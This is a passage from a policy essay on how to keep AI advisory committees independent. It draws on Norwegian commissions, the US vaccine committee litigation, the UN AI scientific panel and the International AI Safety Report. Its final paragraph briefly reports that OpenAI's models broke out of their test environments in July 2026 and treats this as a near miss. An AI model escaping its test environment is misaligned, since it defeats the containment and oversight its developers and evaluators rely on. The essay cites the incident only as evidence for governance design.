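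The Norwegian research has the same gap, but it shows where control is tightest. In the 413 commissions that Hesstvedt and Christensen examined, the finance ministry appointed significantly more of its own officials as secretaries and more senior civil servants as members than other ministries did. It also chose more academics who had served only governments of one political side. The culture ministry did less of all this. The researchers attribute the pattern to politicians caring most about expensive, prominent subjects and to strong ministries having more staff to steer commissions, though they could not rule out other causes. The labour ministry was an exception, choosing fewer academics who had served only one side than they expected. Norway has an unusually expert and unpolitical civil service, so the results may not apply elsewhere. But AI is now a prominent subject, and in the United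 States and Britain much of the work on it happens close to the President or the prime minister, where we would expect the most control based on these findings.

Several countries have tried to reduce the conflict by giving promotion and regulation to separate bodies. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) provides some support for that approach. Across a broad set of US agencies, those with more programmes performed worse, largely because they more often had to take conflicting stances towards the same targets. An agency that both subsidises and inspects AI companies would be in that position.

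However, Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, disputes the common view that mixed missions explain particular disasters, including Fukushima. Japan's nuclear regulator is one of the book's three main cases, according to a Cato Institute review. Carrigan and the 2018 comparison can both be right, because mixed missions may make agencies somewhat worse on average without having caused a given accident. In Japan, a shared belief that reactors were safe would have outlasted any reorganisation. The 2018 comparison also cannot rule out that governments give many jobs to agencies whose work is already hard. It covers agencies' performance, so what it implies for their advisers is a guess.

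### The vaccine committee and the power to dismiss

Most of the sponsors in the table wanted more of a technology than their advisers did. In the dispute over the US vaccine committee, the sponsor wanted less. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, distrusted vaccines that the committee recommended, and he replaced all its members. EPA has also dismissed its air advisers under both parties, and David Nutt lost his post for arguing that some drugs were less dangerous than the law implied.

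Even a cautious government could misuse the power to dismiss members of an AI committee. A minister keen on AI could remove advisers who warn that a model is dangerous, but a successor who feared AI could also remove advisers who found a model safe. In either case, the remaining experts would learn which answer lets them keep their positions.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions (Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026)). Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of the new appointees and concluded that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He also set aside the new committee's votes and blocked a January decision to cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children.

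The government appealed only against the order on the appointees, Raymond reports, and let the rest stand. The court was quite effective at undoing decisions but had much more trouble with the committee's membership. At the appeal hearing in October, the chief judge said that Murphy had not explained what harm he meant to prevent by blocking the appointees. The government complained that it could not safely appoint anyone else, because a court might block them too. By then the committee had cancelled two meetings and lacked the quorum to issue recommendations on flu shots. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December.

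A judge can suspend unsuitable advisers but cannot choose better ones, so a successful lawsuit may leave the government with no advice. That is a serious loss for vaccines, because doctors and insurers wait for the committee's recommendations, but it would matter much less to a government that preferred to hear nothing about the risks of AI. A better rule would keep existing members in their seats until the sponsor had lawfully replaced them, and require a stated reason, such as misconduct, for removing them earlier. Courts could then enforce the rule by leaving a working committee in place. However, the rule would also protect a bad committee from a minister with good reasons to change it.

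### Advice from outside any one government

Governments could instead take advice from a body that none of them controls alone. The UN General Assembly created one such body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Member states appointed its 40 members from a shortlist drawn up by the Secretary-General.

In July 2026, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel's preliminary report. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the panel has yielded to anyone's influence, though it does not accuse the panel of doing so. The report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with money from the technology sector) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. It included no declarations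 of members' interests. The panel's secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policies on digital technology, an arrangement similar to that of the Norwegian secretariats.

The preliminary report also said that "no member endorses every point" but did not show who disagreed about what, or why. It warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but it relied heavily on evidence from developers. Tucker and colleagues thought the report gave more space to catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members.

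That last complaint is mild evidence of independence from governments, because states that want AI to grow would be unlikely to shape a report that dwelt on catastrophe. The focus on catastrophe may still show that a few scientists had too much influence over the agenda. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

They proposed that the panel publish its method for reaching conclusions, records of its deliberations, and members' competing views. They also asked for a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding that no donor could tie to a particular result, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. Publishing the deliberations is the riskiest proposal because members may become more guarded, as the reactor committee did in 1966. Summaries that don't say who held which opinion, which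 Harold Price once suggested for that committee, would avoid most of the problem.

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on advanced AI. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD may each nominate someone to a panel that advises the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on its content. The experts who wrote the January 2025 edition had full discretion over the text, according to its introduction. Governments have much more control over the climate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line.

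Not all the nominees are disinterested scientists. By July 2025 there were 31 nominees, more than half of whom worked for a government or an international organisation. The list included the head of Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure, a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, and Sony's chief technology officer, whom Japan nominated. Their comments may be well informed. The chair can decline them, and how often he does so would be the best measure of the rule's strength.

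An international body of either kind does not depend on a single ministry, but it is also further from the decisions. Neither of these two bodies advises a particular government on whether to deploy a particular system, so neither gives adverse advice in the strict sense. They could still make a national committee's silence easier to interpret. If an international report described a danger that a country's own advisers had never mentioned, that country's legislators would have good reason to ask why.

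### What is different about AI

Some of the ten features should work as well for AI as for reactors or drugs. Any committee can vote simultaneously and publish its minority views, and a parliament can establish any committee by law. Five things about AI weaken the other features.

A few companies hold most of the evidence about advanced models. Drug companies also run their own trials, but they have to satisfy the FDA before selling a medicine in America, while British officials test unreleased AI models only because developers agree to it. The rights to publish advice and start inquiries do little for a committee that has never seen the important results. A legal power to demand evidence would partly make up for this, particularly if it covered tests that a company considered but chose not to run. The EU's scientific panel already has a limited version of this power, through the AI Office.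 Advisers should also state who produced the evidence behind each conclusion, so that readers can tell a company's own measurements from independent ones.

The same companies employ many of the people who understand the evidence, which makes rules on members' ties harder to write. On drug panels, members with ties to several companies seemed to favour none of them, and the same might hold when a committee judges one company's model. It would not hold when the committee considers whether to regulate all advanced models, because a consultant to three AI laboratories has three reasons to oppose the same rule. A committee could let company employees present evidence and answer questions but not vote or edit the advice. It could also recruit former employees who have given up their shares, although some of them will hope to return to the companies.

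A detailed public warning about a model that helps people build weapons might itself help them do so. Governments therefore have a better argument for confidentiality than the Atomic Energy Commission had in 1956, and that confidentiality limits both publication and outside scrutiny. One substitute is to show everything to a second audience with security clearance, such as a small committee of legislators. Another is to publish the number of objections without their content. In the invented example with 1,000 decisions, silence misled outsiders because they didn't know that the sponsor had hidden half the objections. If the ethics committee published only the total, outsiders would notice that some objections were missing and could correct their estimate of the risk. The committee could also name the decision it objected to while keeping its reasons secret.

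The pace of AI development mostly weakens the protections that depend on courts and fixed schedules. The soot limit changed in 2013, seven years after the advice, which was tolerable because soot had changed little in that time. An AI model would probably be obsolete by the time a judge ordered a minister to explain why he had ignored a warning about it. Long fixed terms also protect members whose knowledge is out of date. Short deadlines would help, and the EU gives its AI Office two weeks to process an alert. But a deadline needs a consequence, so a government could agree in advance to suspend any of its own systems if it misses the deadline for answering a formal warning about that system. The suspension would last until the government answered. Ministers would still make the final decision, but they could not keep the system running past the deadline without answering the warning. The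 committee would also need to act quickly, which is difficult for part-time members who must first assemble a majority.

There have also been few AI disasters to learn from. EPA's advisers could cite studies of deaths in real cities, and judges could check whether the agency had answered them. AI advisers will more often have to say what the reactor committee said in 1956, that there is too little information to be sure. A sponsor who wants to go ahead can easily treat that as permission. A record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each release of a type of model had a 14% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of 20 releases in a row without one. Each new model differs from the last, so even a long record may be a poor guide to the next release.

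The reactor committee had the same difficulty, and its experience suggests two remedies. First, members could discuss the evidence and then write down their own probabilities at the same time, and the committee could publish the range. Harold Vance and his fellow commissioners would have found it harder to call the Detroit permit reasonable if the letter had disclosed that some advisers were only 50% confident of getting the assurance they wanted. Second, the government could state how confident its advisers must be for a project to proceed before it announces a launch date or spends the money. Near misses could also supply some of the missing experience. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in July 2026, advisers had something specific to ask every developer about, as the committee that examined the Detroit plant did after the partial meltdown of a small test reactor.
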